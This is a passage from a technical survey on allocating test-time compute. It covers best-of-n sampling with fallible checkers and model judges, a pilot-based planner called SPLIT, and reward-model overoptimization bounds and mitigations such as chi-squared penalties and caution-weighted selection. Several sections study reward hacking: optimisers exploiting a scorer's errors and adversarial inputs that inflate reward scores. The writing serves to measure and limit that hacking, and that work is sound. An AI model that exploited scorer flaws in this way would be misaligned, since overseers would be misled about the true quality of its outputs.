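However many candidates the system draws, the success rate cannot exceed a/s, which is 79% here and which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. After N candidates, drawing one more adds a × (1 − s)^N to the success rate, so the fifth candidate adds 5 percentage points, the ninth adds 1, and the seventeenth adds less than 0.05.

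Success never falls as N grows, so this kind of selection has no hacking threshold. A pass/fail checker gives the most deceptive candidate no advantage over any other candidate that passes. Selection makes an accepted output at most (1 − (1 − s)^N)/s times likelier than under the reference policy, which in the example is about 3 even for very large N. The factor approaches N only on tasks where the checker accepts almost nothing. But wrong submissions still triple, from 7% to 21%, and the formula treats them as no worse than submitting nothing, although a wrong action by an agent is often worse than no action.

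### Why real workloads do worse

The formula describes a single task, but tasks differ in difficulty. If the model solves half of the tasks 59% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average is still 30%. With the same checker, one attempt still succeeds 27% of the time, but four attempts succeed 46% of the time instead of 64%, and the ceiling drops from 79% to 51%. The ceiling on the hard half is only 8%, because nearly everything the checker accepts there is wrong.

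Real benchmarks look much like this. Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%. It is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

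Judges repeat their mistakes too, so asking a judge several times about the same candidate may add little. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works out the favourable case, where the checks err independently and the system accepts a candidate only if every check does. Each further check then multiplies the odds that an accepted candidate is wrong by the ratio of the acceptance rate for wrong candidates to the rate for correct ones, which is 1/9 in the example above. A second check would raise the ceiling from 79% to 97%, while the average number of attempts per acceptance would rise only from 2.9 to 4. But if the second check always gave the same verdict as the first, the ceiling would stay at 79% and checking would cost twice as much.

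To see which case is closer to the truth, Iyengar used stored verdicts from eight model judges. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, and the majority of the calls decided. Using nine calls instead of one lowers the ceiling exactly when it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This happened by a small margin on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, where acceptance rose from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such answers even more likely to pass. Measured success on MATH-500 barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised success by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

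Repeated judging can therefore help a lot or not at all, and you need labels to tell which. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an algorithm for dividing a fixed number of judge calls among many candidates. It assumes that each call returns the candidate's fixed average score plus independent noise. With enough calls the noise averages out, but a wrong answer that the judge rates highly on average will still pass.

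### From pilot to plan

SPLIT allows for all of these complications and estimates their size from data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a pilot. Draw typically 8 to 64 samples per task from each candidate model, record what the checker makes of each sample, and label each sample as correct or not.
2. Fit the error rates: how success varies across tasks, how strongly the models' failures coincide, how often the checker accepts right and wrong candidates, and how often repeated judge calls agree.
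3. List the affordable configurations, meaning combinations of models, numbers of samples, and judge calls or acceptance thresholds, and predict the success of each by averaging the formula over the fitted range of tasks.
4. Choose the configuration with the highest prediction.

In step 2, the success rates of individual tasks are hard to estimate from a few samples. A model that fails all 8 attempts at a task probably has a low success rate on it, but not necessarily zero. SPLIT first fits a distribution of success rates to all the pilot tasks together, then adjusts it for each task's own results. For example, if the fitted distribution is a beta with parameters 0.5 and 1, which has a mean of 33%, a task with 0 successes in 8 attempts gets an estimate of 5%.

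Step 3 shows why the model has to include the agreement between judge calls. Suppose each task has a budget of 64 units, and each sample or judge call uses one unit. The budget covers either 32 samples with one call each or 6 samples with nine calls each. With the error rates used above, the 32 samples give 79% success. The 6 samples give 88% if the nine calls err independently, but only 73% if they always agree. A planner that assumed independence would choose the 6 samples in both cases.

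Average error rates can also mislead. On GPQA, the judges' leniency varied with question difficulty. When Iyengar fitted one set of judge error rates to all tasks, the model predicted that nine calls would add 10.0 points with 64 candidates, about twice the actual gain of 4.8. Averaging over the pilot tasks' own candidates and verdicts gave a prediction of 4.6.

### How close the plans came

Iyengar tested SPLIT on publicly available stored samples and verdicts from seven benchmarks, covering 26 models and 175 agent systems. Five of the benchmarks tested how well SPLIT chooses a configuration. In each test, Iyengar gave SPLIT the labels for a random half of the tasks, usually with 32 samples per task, and SPLIT chose a configuration for each of several budgets. Iyengar then used the other half of the tasks to compare each choice with the best one in hindsight, and repeated the test over 5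 or 10 random splits. The loss from not knowing the best choice ranged from 0.02 to about 0.8 percentage points.

The table gives the average loss in points for SPLIT and several fixed rules. A dash means the rule did not apply to that test. CodeContests is a set of programming competition problems.

| Rule | MATH, simulated checker | CodeContests, public tests | MATH-500, model judges | GPQA, model judges | SWE-bench Verified, patch judge |
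|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.94 | – | – | – |
| Use the most accurate model for its cost | 19.81 | 3.74 | – | – | – |
| One judge call per candidate | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 | – |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 | – |
| Fixed acceptance threshold of 0.5 | – | – | – | – | 2.62 |
| No checker | – | – | – | – | 3.58 |

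Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting, but some of the largest losses mean less than they seem to. "Always use the strongest model" lost 12 points on MATH mainly because the smallest budgets were too small for even one sample from that model, so there was no answer to submit, a failure any operator would notice. On CodeContests with real tests, the rule's score was not statistically significantly different from SPLIT's, and it would have been half a point higher than SPLIT's if every model cost the same per token.

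The best variant of SPLIT differs from test to test. On SWE-bench Verified, the loss of 0.33 points came from the variant that lets the checker's error rates differ between tasks. The variant with one set of error rates for all tasks lost 2.36 points, hardly better than a fixed threshold. An operator does not know in advance which variant will do better, but SPLIT can choose the one that better predicted the pilot's own results. This gave a loss of 0.56 points.

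The number of attempts and the strictness of the checker are best chosen together, and the SWE-bench test shows this most clearly for coding agents. The checker was a language model that read each patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting every patch solved 32.5% of issues. Submitting only patches rated at least 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the checker rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches and there was no second attempt to fall back on. The first row of the earlier table shows the same effect, with the checker lowering success from 30% to 27% at N = 1. SPLIT used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

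These figures count a rejected patch as a failure, just like a broken one. An operator who would much rather submit nothing than a broken patch might still filter a single attempt.

### Why a rough forecast can pick the right plan

SPLIT's predictions of success were often far off. On MATH, the largest error among the configurations averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen configuration was only 0.54 points worse than the best. The choice depends only on the order of the predictions, so an error that all configurations share doesn't change it.

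Suppose plan A would really succeed 40% of the time and plan B 42%. If the predictions are 50% and 51%, both are far too high, but the operator still picks B. If they are 50% and 49%, the operator picks A and loses 2 points. This loss cannot exceed the difference between the two prediction errors, here 10 − 7 = 3 points, because the chosen plan had the higher prediction. In the experiments, most of the error came from chance differences between the two halves of the benchmark. On CodeContests, the halves differed in difficulty by 3 to 8 points, which moved the results for all configurations up or down together.

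Zhao and colleagues report a related result with a current model, GPT-6 Astra. They studied how many steps to run between checks in a chain of 16 arithmetic steps, where a failed check sends the model back to the last good result. They fixed their decision rule using separate calibration data, then tested several policies on 100 new chains. Of these, the policy selected by the rule, checking every four steps, met the reliability target with the least computation. However, errors in their sampling data were much more common at some steps than at others, so a single pooled error rate did not describe the data.

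SPLIT has a formal guarantee, but it is too loose to be useful at realistic pilot sizes. It assumes that pilot tasks and later tasks are drawn at random from one population. With 70 tasks in each half and 13 configurations, the margin for sampling error alone is 60 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 10,000 tasks in each half. The support for SPLIT therefore comes from experiments, in which the pilot and test tasks always came from the same public benchmark. When Iyengar forecast the 175 agent systems' results from a small pilot of the oldest ones, every method greatly underestimated success because later systems were much stronger. The pilot has to use the model and checker that the operator will deploy, because a new model can change the error rates of both.

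The pilot also needs many labels. At 32 samples per task, half of CodeContests requires 2,240 labels for each model. A hidden test suite, if available, can supply them with little effort. If an expert has to label the samples, the operator could reasonably use 8 samples per task and fewer models, and accept a rougher choice.

SPLIT forecasts less well when the system submits the top-rated candidate instead of a random accepted one. With many candidates, the forecast then depends on the few labels at the top of the ranking, as a sweep does. On SWE-bench Verified, with a pilot of six attempts per issue, SPLIT's forecasts for larger budgets were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple power law fitted to the pilot. The forecast for 16 attempts was 2.4 points too high with the observed tails of the score distribution, and 7.4 points too low when they were replaced with tails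 from a normal distribution.

This is inconvenient because submitting the top-rated patch also worked better there, beating the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 points at 16 attempts. The advantage does not hold everywhere, though. On MATH-500, choosing by a combined score from many checkers reached 86% to 93%, compared with about 81% for judges that only accepted or rejected. On GPQA, the combined score reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. A sweep is safer for an operator who wants to submit the top-rated candidate, because it does not require modelling the tail.

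### Stopping at the first acceptance

If the system picks at random among accepted candidates, it can stop at the first one, which is as likely to be correct as any other. In the opening example, with a limit of 16 attempts, the system then uses 2.9 attempts on average and still succeeds 79% of the time. It can't stop early if it submits the top-rated candidate, because a later one might score higher.

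Iyengar simulated early stopping on CodeContests, using success and acceptance rates measured on each task. With a separate budget for each task, success stayed about the same and the cost fell by 5% to 25%. The saving was smaller than in the example because most of these problems are too hard for any of the models, so their budgets were used up without any attempt being accepted.

The system can also use the savings on tasks that have no accepted candidate yet. This raised success from 15.3% to 16.0% at the largest budget, and by an average of 0.37 points over four budgets. A more elaborate policy, which also switched models based on what had failed so far, gained 0.56 points, but the difference between the two policies was not significant. Both gains are small, but early stopping needs no extra labels and very little code.

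However, late acceptances are less reliable than early ones. In the earlier workload, where the model solves half of the tasks 59% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, a candidate accepted on the first attempt is correct 79% of the time. When the checker rejects four attempts and accepts the fifth, the candidate is correct only 27% of the time, because most tasks that reach a fifth attempt are ones the model rarely solves. A shared budget allocates more attempts to these tasks, so an operator who uses one should still limit the attempts at each task or apply a stricter check to late acceptances.

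### A different budget for each request

SPLIT chooses one plan for a whole workload. Several other methods from 2026 set a budget for each request, because an easy question doesn't need 16 attempts. When a checker is available, the simplest method is to give every task one attempt, set aside the tasks with an accepted candidate, and repeat with the rest. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that when nothing is known in advance about which tasks are hard, no other way of ordering independent attempts solves more tasks with the same total number of attempts. The proof also covers imperfect checkers that accept correct candidates more often than wrong ones, but it counts correct acceptances without penalising wrong ones.

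On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software issues, the method needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve a given number of issues than working on each issue until it was solved. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the baseline can spend its entire budget on one impossible issue, and any reasonable limit per task would prevent the worst of this.

Many published methods give harder tasks more attempts, and Bae shows when this fails. If a model solves a task with probability p, adding one attempt to k already planned raises the chance of solving it by p × (1 − p)^k. This gain is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). A fourth attempt adds 10.5 points on a task with a 25% success rate, but only 1 point at a 1% success rate and 0.1 points at 90%. Extra attempts should therefore go to tasks of medium difficulty. Bae compared several rules with the best possible division of an average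 of 16 attempts per problem, and gave every rule the true success rates. On workloads that the model mostly failed, the best of the rules that give harder tasks more attempts achieved at most 13% of the possible gain over an equal split.

With a checker, improving on simple turn-taking requires knowing which tasks are solvable. Bae found that a related model's results on the same tasks are a good source of this knowledge. On the hardest workload, using them raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27%, while predictions from the problem text gained little or nothing. The benefit also depended on a very accurate checker. The gain fell by about 40% when the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers, and almost vanished at 5%, because simple turn-taking was then also dropping hopeless tasks from the queue after the checker accepted a wrong answer. Most deployed agents face new requests and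 have worse checkers than this. Nightly regression tests suit this method better because they repeat the same tasks.

Other methods take the most common answer instead of using a checker. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) draws two answers to every question, stops sampling where they agree, and splits the remaining budget equally among the questions where they differ. Over five open models and five benchmarks, this beat an equal split of the same total budget by 2.3 points on average, without any labels. But two identical wrong answers also stop the sampling, and the method needs short answers that a program can compare. Two patches for the same bug, for example, will nearly always differ in their text even if both work.

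Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) use a labelled pilot in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*. They collected 48 responses to each question and calculated how accurate a majority vote would be with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of them. They then set a penalty per sample, gave each question the budget with the highest accuracy after subtracting the total penalty, and adjusted the penalty until the average budget matched the target. They trained a small classifier to predict this budget for new questions from features such as length and wording, plus one model call that takes little compute. As in Bae's analysis, the best budgets were largest for questions of medium difficulty.

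With an average of three samples allowed, the classifier beat a fixed budget on MATH by 5.2 to 6.4 points, depending on the model. However, the fixed budget could only take the listed values, so it used two samples instead of three, and a vote between two answers is no better than a single answer. Against random budgets that used the full average of three, the classifier gained about 4 points. That is still more than early stopping gained on CodeContests, but the MATH test used majority voting, while CodeContests used a checker on code.

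An operator without labels could write the allocation rules by hand. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) describes a controller that scores each prompt on readable features, such as length, ambiguity and the number of mathematical symbols, and converts the result into a budget of up to 8 samples. Anyone can see why a prompt got its budget. On two sets of mathematics problems, the controller used 1.4% to 14.5% fewer samples than always drawing 8, and accuracy was about the same or slightly lower. With savings that small, a fixed limit is easier to justify.

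## How far can a learned scorer be trusted before divergence must stop?

Unlike a pass/fail checker, a reward model rates candidates on a continuous scale, so a system that keeps the top-rated candidate may be keeping the one the model overrates most. A sweep over sample counts can find the hacking threshold, the point where more samples start to lower true quality, only if it falls within the pool of candidates already drawn. If the quality curve always had the same shape, the operator could calculate the best budget from a few measurements, even if that budget was larger than the pool.

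### Reading a budget off a fitted curve

Gao and colleagues proposed two such shapes in 2022. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The gain in real quality over the reference policy is then

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve to measurements, and this β is unrelated to the likelihood-ratio cap. A larger α makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger β bends the curve down sooner.

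The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller reward model and measured real quality with the large one. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

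The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the KL divergence is α²/4β² and the gain is α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which equals 4 when n is just under 148.

| Candidates (n) | KL (nats) | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
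| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

To fit the coefficients, the operator divides each measured gain by its d. Under the formula, this ratio equals α − βd, so the points plotted against d should lie on a straight line with intercept α and slope −β. If they clearly don't, the formula does not describe this scorer and the operator should go back to the plain sweep.

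Small errors in the fit change the calculated budget a lot. If the operator estimates β at 0.3 instead of 0.25, the calculated peak is at 43 samples, and at 0.2 it is at about 1,400. These errors lose only 3% and 6% of the possible gain, respectively, because the peak is so flat. But drawing 1,400 samples takes over 30 times as much compute as drawing 43, and makes a rare exploit much more likely to turn up, so a sample budget at the lower end of the plausible range is the better choice.

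The extrapolation is harder to trust. One successful prediction, for one family of models, does not rule out a flaw that appears only beyond the pool. Averages also hide differences between individual questions. Gao and colleagues list the winning answers at different n for a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best-of-10 answer was "A sponge", the best-of-100 answer was about tornadoes, and the best-of-30,000 answer, about potholes, had the highest real score.

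Larger scorers had a smaller β, and both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the scorer's size. Halving β in the example would double the peak gain but move the peak to 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. With a good enough scorer, sampling becomes too expensive long before the average quality starts to fall. More training data also gave higher quality and less overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no clean pattern as the data increased. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

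For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The coefficients in the example would put it at a KL of about 400 nats instead of 4, so an operator cannot reuse one method's coefficients for the other. Adding a KL penalty during training had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve real quality at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

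In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in direct alignment methods. These methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL penalty, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the data support a rise and fall but hardly distinguish the two formulas.

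Many of the runs with loose KL limits performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones predicted the quality of the summaries. An operator who fine-tunes a model this way therefore has to judge the outputs of intermediate versions, much as they would compare outputs at several values of n in a sweep.

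### How the budget should grow with the scorer's data

A scorer trained on more human comparisons should tolerate more optimization, but Gao and colleagues had no formula for how much more. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats the KL divergence allowed (K) and the number of comparisons that trained the scorer (M) as separate budgets.

Their model is a simple selection problem. There is a large collection of possible responses, and the quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The M comparisons each show which of two responses is better, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the qualities nor the prompt. The reference policy picks a relevant response without any knowledge of quality. The optimised policy sees the comparisons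 and may move up to K nats away. Its average gain is then at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula is the lower of two limits. First, moving K nats away from a policy whose responses don't depend on quality can raise the average of a normally distributed quality by at most σ√(2K), whatever the data. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about the others, so the optimised policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above average.

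Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which a policy gains at least a constant times σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}). They conclude that the budget K should grow like log(pM), since a smaller budget misses possible gains and a larger one risks overoptimization.

This is useful as a rule for growth, but it doesn't give a starting level. If p is 5% and M is 30,000, the guaranteed gain stops growing at 2.5 nats and the ceiling on the gain at 8.0. With best-of-n, that range runs from 32 to about 8,000 samples, and nobody can measure p for a real workload. Ten times as much data adds 1.15 nats to the first figure and 2.3 to the second, which multiplies n by between 3 and 10. An operator whose supplier retrains the scorer on ten times the data could extend the next sweep to ten times the old n, but should not raise the limit on that basis alone.

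The theorem also identifies only the point where extra divergence stops helping, not where it starts to hurt. The scorer in its construction is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons, and with such a scorer a larger K adds nothing but does no harm. Trained reward models fall short of this ideal, and their systematic errors cause quality to fall when divergence grows too large.

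In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels. The researchers trained scorers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest real quality each scorer reached at any n. For the smallest scorer, this peak closely followed the square root of log M (R² of 0.992), though plain log M fitted almost as well (0.990). For the two larger scorers with noise-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The pattern held when random noise flipped a third of the labels, and when a softer, exponentially weighted selection replaced best-of-n.

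These results support the prediction about how much the data can improve quality. They are weaker evidence for the budget rule, because the researchers fitted the height of the peak and not the K at which it occurred.

### When no KL budget protects

All these curves assume that a small KL divergence means a small amount of damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption can fail completely. Their condition concerns the tail of the score distribution, meaning how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. Normal distributions have light tails, while the size of stock-market gains and losses is usually heavy-tailed.

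Take a reference policy whose score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (for t above 1), so that its average score is 1.5. Now change the policy in one respect:

1. Pick a very high threshold, say t = 10,000. The reference policy exceeds it once in a trillion outputs.
2. Raise the total probability of the outputs above it to 10/t, or one in a thousand, and scale the rest down slightly.

The outputs above the threshold have an average score of 15,000, so they add 15 to the overall average. The KL divergence is about 0.001 × log(0.001 ÷ 10⁻¹²), or 0.02 nats. With a threshold of a million, the same gain requires only 0.0003 nats. A policy can reach any average score within any KL budget above zero by raising the threshold further. If the extreme scores are errors, real quality stays about the same, since 99.9% of the outputs are unchanged.

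This doesn't work with a light tail. If the score exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the same change at t = 10,000 adds 10 to the average score but requires 10 nats of divergence, and raising t further doesn't reduce that amount.

The theorem applies only if the scorer's errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed with a finite mean, while real quality is light-tailed. The errors can depend on quality. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the KL.

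They also prove that loosening the KL penalty raises real quality without bound if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by an exponential of its score. When the score is quality plus an independent error, this exponential is the product of a factor for quality and a factor for the error, so the optimization always raises quality as well.

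Whether a scorer's errors are independent of quality matters as much as how heavy their tail is. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for very good and very bad outputs, but its errors on mediocre ones have a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so strong selection brings quality back to the average. They think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

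One study tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. A search for adversarial inputs found none that an optimiser could exploit at low divergence. Using the best of them in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by about 0.02. The search did not cover all possible inputs, and a scorer that measures reward in money or page views could easily have heavier tails than these two models.

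Best-of-n is much less exposed to the low-KL trick. The example makes the extreme outputs a billion times more likely, and best-of-n would need a billion samples to do that. Heavy-tailed errors can still eliminate the benefit of selection. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, outputs with extremely high scores are on average no better than random ones. *Whether or Where?* (2026) similarly finds that when real quality is bounded and errors are independent, the quality of best-of-n outputs keeps improving, levels off or returns to the reference policy's average as n grows, depending on the error tail.

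A bounded scorer, such as a checklist scored from 0 to 1, rules out the theorem's extreme case. Clipping an unbounded score has the same effect, but it can discard real information. For example, a trading agent whose reward is clipped at a moderate loss has no reason to prefer that loss to a ruinous one.

Another remedy is to measure divergence with chi-squared instead of KL. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared change in likelihood ratio, so it rises sharply when a policy makes rare outputs much more likely. The policy in the example is 0.02 nats from the reference policy in KL, but its chi-squared divergence (with the customary factor of one half) is about 500,000. A note on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the series of posts that grew into the paper, cites a 2025 proof by Cassidy Laidlaw. The proof shows that a chi-squared limit bounds the gap between the proxy and the true reward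 if the two are sufficiently correlated under the reference policy.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports experiments with Rényi divergences, a related family that also gives large ratios more weight. When an optimiser attacked a reward model with unusual token sequences under a KL penalty, real quality rose sharply and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, it typically rose and levelled off.

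### A selection rule that stops by itself

Huang and colleagues build chi-squared divergence into the selection, so drawing more candidates no longer increases reliance on the scorer. They assume the scorer is accurate on average, with mean squared error ε² on the model's ordinary outputs. Best-of-n makes an output at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the selected outputs can be as large as n × ε².

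Suppose a scorer is exactly right about 399 outputs in 400 but rates the remaining one, which is worthless, above everything else. If scores run from 0 to 1, its ε is only about 0.05. Best-of-16 returns a worthless output 4% of the time, and the rate rises to 15% for best-of-64 and 63% for best-of-400.

Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall from a good comparison policy is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

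C/n + √(n × ε²),

where C measures how much likelier the comparison policy makes its own outputs than the reference policy does. The first term falls as n grows, because good candidates are more likely to turn up. The second grows because of the scorer's errors. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only with ε^(2/3), so a scorer with an eighth of the error reduces it to a quarter. Their own rule, InferenceTimePessimism, reduces it to an eighth, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate.

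The rule maximises the average score minus a penalty weight w (β in their notation) times the chi-squared divergence. The solution multiplies each output's reference probability by

max(0, (score − τ) ÷ w),

with the cutoff τ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Outputs that score below τ never come out, and above τ the factor rises in a straight line with the score. The algorithm has three steps:

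1. Draw N candidates, score them, and find the τ at which the factors average one.
2. Go through the candidates in order and accept each with a probability proportional to its factor.
3. Return the first accepted candidate, or an additional draw if none is accepted.

Take a model that can write only four outputs, all equally likely, with scores of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.

| Score | Best-of-n, unlimited n | Pessimistic rule, w = 0.2 | Pessimistic rule, w = 0.6 |
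|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 75% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

However many candidates the system draws, the pessimistic rule settles at these percentages. The factors average one, so τ is never lower than the average score minus w. No output can therefore become more than

1 + (highest score − average score) ÷ w

times likelier, apart from the error in estimating τ. So w acts as a likelihood-ratio cap, and N only determines how closely the system approximates the intended behaviour. With scores from 0 to 1 and an average of 0.5, a w of 0.033 gives about the same cap as best-of-16.

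Huang and colleagues call the rule "scaling-monotonic", meaning that for a fixed w, their guarantee holds at every sufficiently large N, so quality never drops below the guaranteed level. Extra candidates don't always help, because quality that starts above that level can still fall towards it as N grows.

The operator has to set w instead of tuning n. In theory, the best w is about ε/√C, but an operator knows neither ε nor C. Huang and colleagues tried a range of values and compared the results with the correct answers, which requires a labelled pool, just as a sweep over n does. They suggest tuning only w and making N as large as the computing budget allows.

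Their experiments tested the rule with n far too large, at 8,192 candidates per question. With a weak reward model and Microsoft's small model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 5.6% compared with a single draw. The pessimistic rule at its best w raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences across three benchmarks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers tuned w but not n. An operator who has the resources to tune w can also tune n, and *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that the pessimistic rule struggles to beat best-of-n when n is also set to its best value.

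### Marking down unusual candidates

The pessimistic rule penalises every departure from ordinary behaviour in the same way, whether or not the scorer is unreliable there. *From Curiosity to Caution*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, proposes lowering the scores of individual candidates that look unfamiliar:

adjusted score = reward model's score − weight × unfamiliarity.

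The system then keeps the candidate with the highest adjusted score. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response. They train it only on ordinary responses from the language model, so it predicts well for similar responses and badly for strange ones, and its prediction error measures unfamiliarity. This training requires prompts but no labels. The method reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards an agent for visiting places where its predictions fail.

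The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with up to 512 candidates. The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K. MATH-500 has harder problems, and BigBench-Hard tests other kinds of reasoning.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
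|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Unfamiliarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution beats the reward model by 3.3 points when each uses its best n, which is a fairer comparison than the 9.6-point gap at n = 512. Caution also loses much less accuracy when n is too large, though it still drops by 1.5 points. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best. The reward model was evidently so poor there that giving it any weight made results worse.

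Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a particular format. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a wordy wrong answer at or near the top of 1,000 responses, and caution moved it down to 996th. That answer hadn't followed the format, which would have made it look unfamiliar. Wrong answers on real tasks don't always have such an obvious flaw, and caution would also lower the score of a brilliant but unusual solution.

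The new parameter is the penalty's weight in the adjusted score. The researchers varied it on GSM8K from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (unfamiliarity only).

| Penalty's share | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at n = 512 | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |

Any weight from 0.6 upwards works well, so the weight needs less precise tuning than n does for an unprotected reward model. But the best weight depends on how reliable the reward model is on the task, and measuring that reliability requires labelled answers.

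Caution does not limit divergence, either. It changes which candidate the system picks, but the system still draws n candidates and returns one, so an exploit that looks familiar can become n times as likely. An operator worried about such exploits needs a limit on n as well as the penalty.

### Choosing the parameter from the scores alone

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) tries to set the degree of pessimism for each prompt without labels. It uses the proxy scores to estimate how densely responses cluster near the maximum score. The method selects much like best-of-n when high scores are very rare, and more cautiously when many responses score near the maximum.

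*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* shows that best-of-n can keep improving even when the scores are heavy-tailed, provided that correct responses dominate the tail. If wrong responses dominate it, drawing more candidates makes the results worse. Both cases can produce the same distribution of scores, so an operator has to label some of the top-rated candidates to tell them apart.

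## How can a tolerated risk be turned into a limit?

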